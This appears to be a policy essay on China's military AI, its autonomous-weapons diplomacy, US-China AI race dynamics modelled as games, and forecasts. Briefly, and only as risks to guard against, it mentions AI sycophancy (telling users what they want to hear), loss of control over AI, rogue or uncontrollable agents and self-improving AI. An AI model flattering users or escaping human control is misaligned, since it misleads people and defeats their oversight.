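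Data is another worry. An army has few real battles to learn from and an enemy who hides and lies, whereas a company training a shopping algorithm has millions of reliable examples. Intercepted messages and reconnaissance images also arrive without labels describing their contents. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes a PLA Daily article arguing that commanders should make the final decisions, partly because AI is a "black box" whose errors are hard to detect. In June 2026, according to Monexus News' *Beijing’s AI anxiety* (2026), the PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear.

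Despite these doubts, the writers haven't given up on AI. One of them hoped it would make the problems of conventional warfare irrelevant, and compared them to the horse manure on London's streets in the early twentieth century, which stopped mattering once cars replaced horses. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well and is still betting on the technology.

The most common safeguard in these writings is that a human commander keeps the final say. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the rise mainly reflects more coverage of the subject rather than growing caution.

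The principle also leaves open how much a human must decide. In the PLA Daily article that The Week describes, the preferred arrangement is that "humans plan and AI executes". Under that arrangement, an officer who approved a plan in the morning could say he had made the decision, even if drones chose the individual targets that afternoon.

### Purges and bad data

In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By then, five of the six men Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. Lim points out that the PLA is running short of experienced commanders at the same time as it describes them as irreplaceable.

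He thinks the purges will also damage the AI. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. If a planning system is trained on their reports, it will learn the exaggerations too, and a leader may trust them more because they come from a computer. The problem is smaller for systems that rely on sensor data, such as sonar recordings, because that data doesn't come from officers' reports.

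The PLA Daily writes about bad training data and falsified reports, but Lim found no article that connects the purges to the quality of military AI. He accepts that officers may see the connection and be unable to publish it. Their silence would still be a serious weakness, because the army couldn't openly discuss one of the most likely causes of failure.

### A narrow ban on autonomous weapons

China's diplomats have supported a ban on some autonomous weapons for years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries that wanted new international law, but with the note "on use only". A ban on use alone would let China keep developing and stockpiling the weapons.

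China also defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it said that an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human controls it at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* calls these criteria cumulative, meaning that a weapon would be banned only if it met all of them. A swarm of drones that picked its own targets would therefore be acceptable as long as an officer could call it back. Few armies would want a weapon they could never stop, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting this ban.

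China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that it supports negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", after countries have agreed on definitions and scope. It wants the talks to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one country can block a decision.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave themselves two more years to work out an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States. Neither names China as an obstacle, but China wasn't one of the seven countries that proposed starting treaty negotiations.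 While others block the talks, China can support a treaty in principle without showing what it would accept.

### Summits and nuclear weapons

China has become less willing to sign documents at the international summits on responsible military AI. In The Hague in 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, backed a more detailed blueprint, but China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but China and the United States declined.

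None of these documents was binding, so China would have given up little by signing them. Still, China did not object to everything in them. The Seoul blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China accepted a version of that idea two months later.

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point, which makes the agreement good evidence of China's position. However, the two leaders set up no way to check compliance.

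The promise covers only the decision itself. Since 2022, American nuclear policy has also required human involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The difference could matter a great deal if an AI system analysed satellite and radar signals and reported incoming missiles. A Chinese leader could still make the decision himself, but he might have only minutes and little to go on except the system's report. Yuan (2026) lists nuclear command, control and communications among the military uses of AI that interest China.

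### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Chinese officials continued to urge restraint in 2026. In September, China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, asked governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

Two months later, Xi and Donald Trump seemed to make a much stronger commitment when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day what they had agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.

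But Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply each time a drone selected a target, while the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

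China's own account of the meeting is even vaguer. According to the report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi had used the same general phrase in Shanghai in July, and the report doesn't mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters report on the same account, has the same wording.

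Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military one, or Xi may have agreed to more in private than China chose to publish. China included the nuclear commitment in its own summary in 2024, so it can publish such promises when it wants to be associated with them. For now, only the 2024 statement counts as a Chinese commitment, because the evidence for the 2026 agreement is an American official's description of it.

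### Would the Party rather trust officers or machines?

Some people expect the Party to resist autonomous weapons because it insists on commanding the army. Others think the Party distrusts its officers so much that it will replace their judgement with AI. Both arguments are based on the Party's desire for control, and some evidence supports each.

The PLA Daily's insistence on human command fits the first argument. But Lim finds that the newspaper's writers defend human command on operational grounds well over 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control. They argue that only a person can bear responsibility for a war. This could be an indirect way for officers to defend their own jobs, and it doesn't show that the Party's leaders agree.

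Automation can also increase central control, because whoever holds a drone's codes can command it without relying on a general who might disobey or stage a coup. A leader who worries about disloyalty might therefore want machines to carry out his orders, even if he would never let one decide whether to go to war.

The second argument is based on the PLA's low opinion of its own officers. A well-known PLA slogan, the "five incapables", refers to commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI decision support partly to compensate for these weaknesses. Fear of the United States is another motive. Bresnick told Lawfare that people in China worry the military gap may be widening, but hope AI will let them leapfrog the Americans.

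Lim found almost no support in the PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI. This is evidence that the idea is not official doctrine, but it is weaker evidence about Xi's intentions, since an army newspaper is unlikely to report that he thinks poorly of its officers. However, the AI programme began years before the latest purges, and many armies with better-regarded officers are buying similar tools. Xi's distrust of his officers may have strengthened the PLA's interest in AI without causing it.

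Senior leaders will most likely keep the big decisions, including any use of nuclear weapons, while machines take over more of the work below them. That would fit both the Party's wish for control and its doubts about officers. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, writes that the PLA's centralized decision-making may make it harder to benefit from AI decision support, so automation could go more slowly than the procurement requests suggest.

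This arrangement could still be dangerous, because an officer can have the final say but no real chance to use it. For example, if each aircraft in the requested 80-aircraft system needed a decision every four minutes, a single officer would have three seconds per decision. The four-minute figure is hypothetical, but a large swarm would create this problem at any realistic pace. The inexperienced officers whom AI is meant to help would also be the least able to notice its mistakes.

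### How the United States compares

The United States has published more than China about how it limits its own weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, but outsiders can judge the Pentagon's conduct against it. China has published nothing comparable for the PLA.

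In practice, the United States is also moving quickly. American forces used AI to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to protect human judgement and accountability had not passed by late November. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its clean record with AI in combat is weak evidence of how carefully it would use AI in such a war.

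China's diplomacy looks more cautious than America's on autonomous weapons, because China at least says it wants a binding ban. America has clearer published rules for both those weapons and nuclear decisions. Neither comparison shows that the PLA itself is more careful. PLA writers understand the risks about as well as their American counterparts do, but there is no public evidence that their warnings have stopped or delayed a Chinese weapon.

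## Would China slow down or accept limits?

The PLA keeps buying AI that its own writers distrust, partly because it fears falling further behind the United States. American developers reason similarly when they say they can't slow down because China won't. But "China won't slow down" could mean that China would keep racing even if the United States stopped, or only that China won't stop while the United States keeps racing. A simple model from game theory shows why the difference matters.

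### The race as a game

Suppose America and China each choose once between slowing AI development and racing. The scores below are invented. America's score comes first, and higher is better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, who thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if China slows, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and that if China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. America then does better by racing whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by slowing. In this situation neither side can put much trust in the other's promise to slow, because each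 gains by breaking it.

Suppose racing could also cause a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, in which each country would lose 20 points no matter whose AI caused it. If the chance of this is 10% whenever either country races, each loses 2 points on average (0.10 × 20) unless both slow down.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

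America now does better by slowing if China slows (3 against 2), and still does better by racing if China races (−1 against −2). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither country gains by changing course alone when both are slowing or both are racing, so each has to guess what the other will do. If *q* is the probability that China slows, America expects 5*q* − 2 from slowing and 3*q* − 1 from racing, so it should slow if *q* is above one half.

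China might race in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and an outside observer couldn't tell which one it was playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race even if America had stopped, whereas in an assurance game it would race only because it expected America to.

### Which beliefs change the game?

One factor is the chance of catastrophe, *p*. With these scores, racing alone is worth 4 − 20*p*, which drops below the 3 points for slowing together once *p* passes 5%. A government that puts the risk at 4% is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 10% is in an assurance game.

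Both governments have to be worried for them to slow down together, though. Suppose America puts the risk at 10% and China puts it at 4%. China then expects a payoff of 3.2 if it races while America slows and 3 if both slow, so it races. America anticipates this and races too, despite its fears.

The tables also assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer doubled the risk to 20%, racing against China would give America −3 and slowing alone −2, so America should slow even if China didn't. That conclusion is more plausible if the leading country creates most of the danger, as it might if its models are the most capable.

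Another important belief concerns how much the winner of an AI race would gain. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a technological lead big enough for "complete world domination". A superintelligence might disable a rival's military command, for example, or improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing rests on several unstated premises, including that AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

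Matt Sheehan doubts that claim, but he told Thompson that "the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real". These views are compatible because a country could gain a good deal from better hacking tools, weapons and exports without dominating the world, and that may be enough to make racing tempting. If winning alone were worth only 2.5 points instead of 4, though, racing wouldn't be tempting against a country that had slowed, even with no risk of catastrophe. Sheehan's doubt also weakens the claim that losing the race would be the end of everything, a belief that makes people willing to accept a high risk of disaster. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly questions Washington's assumption that going as fast as possible is "the only rational play".

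Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear which side they would help. If so, America can adopt them whatever China does. This is a good reply to the objection that testing requirements would let China win, but a long pause in training would set America back much more than a test would.

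Real governments also choose more than once. America could slow for six months, watch what China did, and speed up again if it had to. That makes cooperation easier than in the tables, provided each side can see what the other is doing. A training run inside a data centre is much harder to see than a new product.

### The test of September 2026

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 gave China a slowdown proposal to respond to. As quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Amodei wanted developers to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He said he was more worried because of the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him.

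But Amodei also wanted America and its partners to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to CBS News. The reasoning is that a country with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken, but to Beijing the goal looks like a request to stay behind.

The Chinese replies, collected in a Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia, came within two days. On 13 September the Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI and shutting China out of AI governance, and said that excluding China from innovation would raise the world's risk of losing control of AI. The next day China Daily, the state newspaper for foreign readers, said Amodei, Altman and Musk were making a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing who is invited, and said that "a global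 AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should develop AI openly and inclusively. Of the three, only the ministry speaks for the government. In the remarks Reuters quotes, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

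This was a poor test of whether China would slow down if America did, because the American government wasn't offering to. Donald Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing rules into law would mean losing the race to China. A Chinese official who read the news that week would have concluded that America would keep racing, and in both games China's best response to that is to race too.

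### Does China object to slowing or to the terms?

Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing has rejected calls to slow down because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. If that is Beijing's only objection, it might agree to slow down under a fairer offer.

The two countries would find it hard to agree on a fair limit. Suppose America's best model scores 100 on some scale of capability and China's scores 80. If both countries froze development, America would keep its 20-point lead for good. If they instead capped capability at 110, China could catch up. Each side would have reason to call the version it preferred fair. Amodei's proposal was less attractive to China than either, since he wanted America's lead to be as large as possible.

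China's later behaviour suggests that the terms do matter. By 28 September Guo was calling dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. 杭州网 reports that when the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries in November, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles. In both cases the ministry wanted China to be included.

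However, there is evidence that Beijing doesn't want to slow down on any terms. AI+ depends on better models as well as more users. Neither Xi nor the *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" has called for slower development. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who works on this sort of cooperation, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for Chinese companies or the government. She suggests easier forms of cooperation, such as sharing good cybersecurity practice, keeping AI from terrorists, and holding low-level technical talks.

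Beijing may also think it could stop a dangerous AI after the fact. Lily Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, that the Chinese response to a rogue AI might be to pull the plug, black out the internet and round up those responsible. A government that believed this would think catastrophe unlikely and see little reason to slow down. That confidence is reasonable for a model running in one Chinese data centre, but not for an open-weight model with copies all over the world or for American AI agents attacking China from abroad.

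The terms explain the anger of September well, but changing them probably wouldn't be enough. If Washington offered an equal slowdown, Beijing would most likely refuse it or discuss it at length without agreeing. But Beijing would lose its best excuse, and outsiders would learn more from the refusal than they did from the response to Amodei.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI while their leaders and newspapers argued in public. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led talks in New York on 20 September that were mainly about trade but also covered AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Some reports called the New York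 talks the first such dialogue, but *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster CCTV, lists an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024.

When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical official texts. The agreement was progress, because after the May summit in Beijing only China had announced a dialogue. They still disagreed about what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026).

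The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He says it is currently unclear how either government would convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. But the investor Stephen Wu says in the same article that much depends on what counts as an "incident" and who answers at each end. A stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash would need quite different people on the line.

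It isn't clear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, had told CCTV by early October that he understood it had begun. Bessent described it among his plans for the dialogue on 10 November, and VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether it was running.

The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, had urged the two sides to use the September talks to start discussing how to moderate the pace of AI development. Nothing in the published agreement does that. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent planned to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He had also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and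 the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. These subjects are useful, and shared testing methods might one day help each side check on the other, but discussing them doesn't limit what either country can build.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a new position for him, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. He had told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. At the regional summit that week, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

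China's account of the meeting repeats Xi's usual phrase about human control but doesn't mention guardrails. United Daily News's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* (2026) says the two governments also agreed to write an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", which could include AI. It lists Cai Qi, whose Party commission oversees the CAC, and the head of the NDRC among the Chinese officials present. Both could help turn an agreement into Chinese rules, but their attendance isn't strong evidence that China would accept limits, since they have plenty of other business with America.

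The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, under the same framework as the trade talks, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

All this shows that China will discuss AI risks with its main rival, contrary to what people who say it won't cooperate on anything expected. It doesn't show that China will accept limits, because talking requires very little of it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which America and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. They recommend this course rather than predict it. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that a grand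 bargain or arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### How China changed its mind about climate change

China has refused foreign demands for restraint before and later adopted some of the same aims itself. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that China's climate policy could be a model for AI safety.

China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but it resisted binding emissions limits for years. Its factories were short of electricity, with peak demand often 10–20% above supply, and it argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay more to solve it. Some Chinese commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to slow China's development. The Global Times's writing about Amodei sounds very similar.

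Chan puts the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China, and reported in 2006 that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. Clean technology became a core part of the Five-Year Plan in 2011, and the talk of a conspiracy stopped. Chan doesn't think energy security alone explains the change, because China has plenty of coal and is working hard to use less of it. He concludes that Chinese leaders need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, and that they can do so without believing AGI is imminent.

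This is probably right about how Beijing changes its mind, but the climate example is less encouraging about how long that takes and what follows. A year after the 2006 report, Hu Jintao was still saying that developed countries should cut emissions first. China first promised to stop its emissions from growing in November 2014, with a target date of around 2030. If AI took the same course, eight years would pass between the government's own warning and its first promise of an upper limit.

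Climate policy also let China use the same investments to cut pollution, import less oil and dominate the world market for solar panels and batteries. Slowing down AI has no obvious equivalent benefits, although safer agents and better testing might be good business. The comparison with climate policy therefore applies better to safety measures that help Chinese companies than to a pause.

The evidence also differs, because Chinese scientists could measure droughts in Chinese provinces, while much of the evidence about dangerous AI comes from American companies whose motives Beijing distrusts. A Chinese study of what AI could do to China, on the scale of the 2006 report, would be more persuasive there than American essays.

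Noah Smith also thinks that China must be persuaded of the danger before it will join a slowdown. In the game, too, America's fear of catastrophe isn't enough if China thinks the risk is much lower. To persuade sceptics in general, Smith recommends explaining exactly how AI could kill people. His example in Noahpinion is an angry teenager who uses a superintelligent AI to design a deadly virus and orders it from an unscrupulous laboratory.

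A concrete danger like the one Smith describes may well persuade Chinese leaders more than a theory of superintelligence. But even if they fully believed him, they could respond without slowing AI down, by inspecting laboratories, screening orders for genetic material and forbidding companies to publish the weights of models that are good at biology. Smith says slowing AI would probably help too, but to persuade Beijing to do it, someone would have to show that these less drastic measures weren't enough.

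### Forecast: more fast following

China will probably carry on much as it has for the next year or so, with its developers staying some months behind the Americans and copying what works. The government will probably keep spreading AI through the economy and adding rules for products after they appear. The chip shortage makes anything more ambitious hard to do.

If this forecast is right, new Chinese models will keep matching American ones after a delay, and the binding rules will still barely cover training. A slowdown by American developers would be a more informative test. Chinese progress should then slow as well once Chinese developers had caught up, because they would have to find the next advances themselves with fewer chips. If they kept up their pace and took the lead, that would be strong evidence that China won't slow down even if America does.

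Smith thinks America is "only just barely" ahead, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly estimated that his company was 12 to 18 months behind. A six-month American pause would look reckless if Smith is right, but fairly safe if Liang is.

### Forecast: a faster race with more chips

If chips became plentiful, companies like DeepSeek could train much larger models and run far more automated research, and they probably would, given what Liang reportedly told his investors. It is less clear that the state would organise a race around these companies.

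American policy has made China less likely to slow down or accept limits in the short run. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on 16 November, and Trump said four days later that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". According to KJZZ, he also told reporters that if America didn't sell chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves".

China seems to prefer making its own chips to buying American ones. The Straits Times reports that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was building up its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying that American controls work. If he is right about the orders, they are evidence that China is not racing to AGI now, because a government that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world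 would want every chip it could get. But if China made its own advanced chips, it could race later, and America could not stop it by refusing to sell chips.

One sign that this forecast is right would be a Chinese model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have used that many by October. Another sign would be the government directing most new chips to a few leading laboratories, rather than to companies that want to serve more customers.

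### Forecast: tighter limits after a scare

China paused nuclear approvals after Fukushima and new driverless-taxi licences after the freeze in Wuhan, so an AI accident that hurt people in China would probably lead to restrictions within weeks. The restrictions would probably apply to the product that failed, though, and the company might be free to keep training its successor. The attack on Hugging Face didn't lead to a pause, so a foreign accident may have to be much worse, or closer to China, to have the same effect.

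It is harder to predict how China would respond to clear evidence that AI was improving itself. Such evidence would make catastrophe seem more likely, but also make winning seem more valuable. Suppose it raised China's estimate of the risk from 4% to 10%, and the value of racing alone, before counting the risk, from 4 points to 6. After subtracting 2 points for the risk, racing alone would be worth 4, still more than the 3 points for slowing together. Chinese leaders who had never believed in the American race might decide they had to join it. This is another reason to persuade them of the danger early, before the evidence of AI's power is overwhelming.

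China could accept limits without a treaty. Sheehan, quoted by CBS News, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps developing AI and reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. China could adopt strict tests for hacking and loss of control on that basis without trusting America. It would be less likely to accept a slower pace this way, because no other measure's value depends as much on what the other side does.

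A Chinese rule that let regulators stop a training run, or a company's internal use of a model, because of what the model could do would be strong evidence that China would accept limits. China is drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, and whether it requires tests for loss of control or only asks for good practice will be an early indication. A regulator delaying an important Chinese model for safety reasons would be even better evidence. Stricter export licences would be weak evidence, since Beijing has other reasons to keep its best technology at home.
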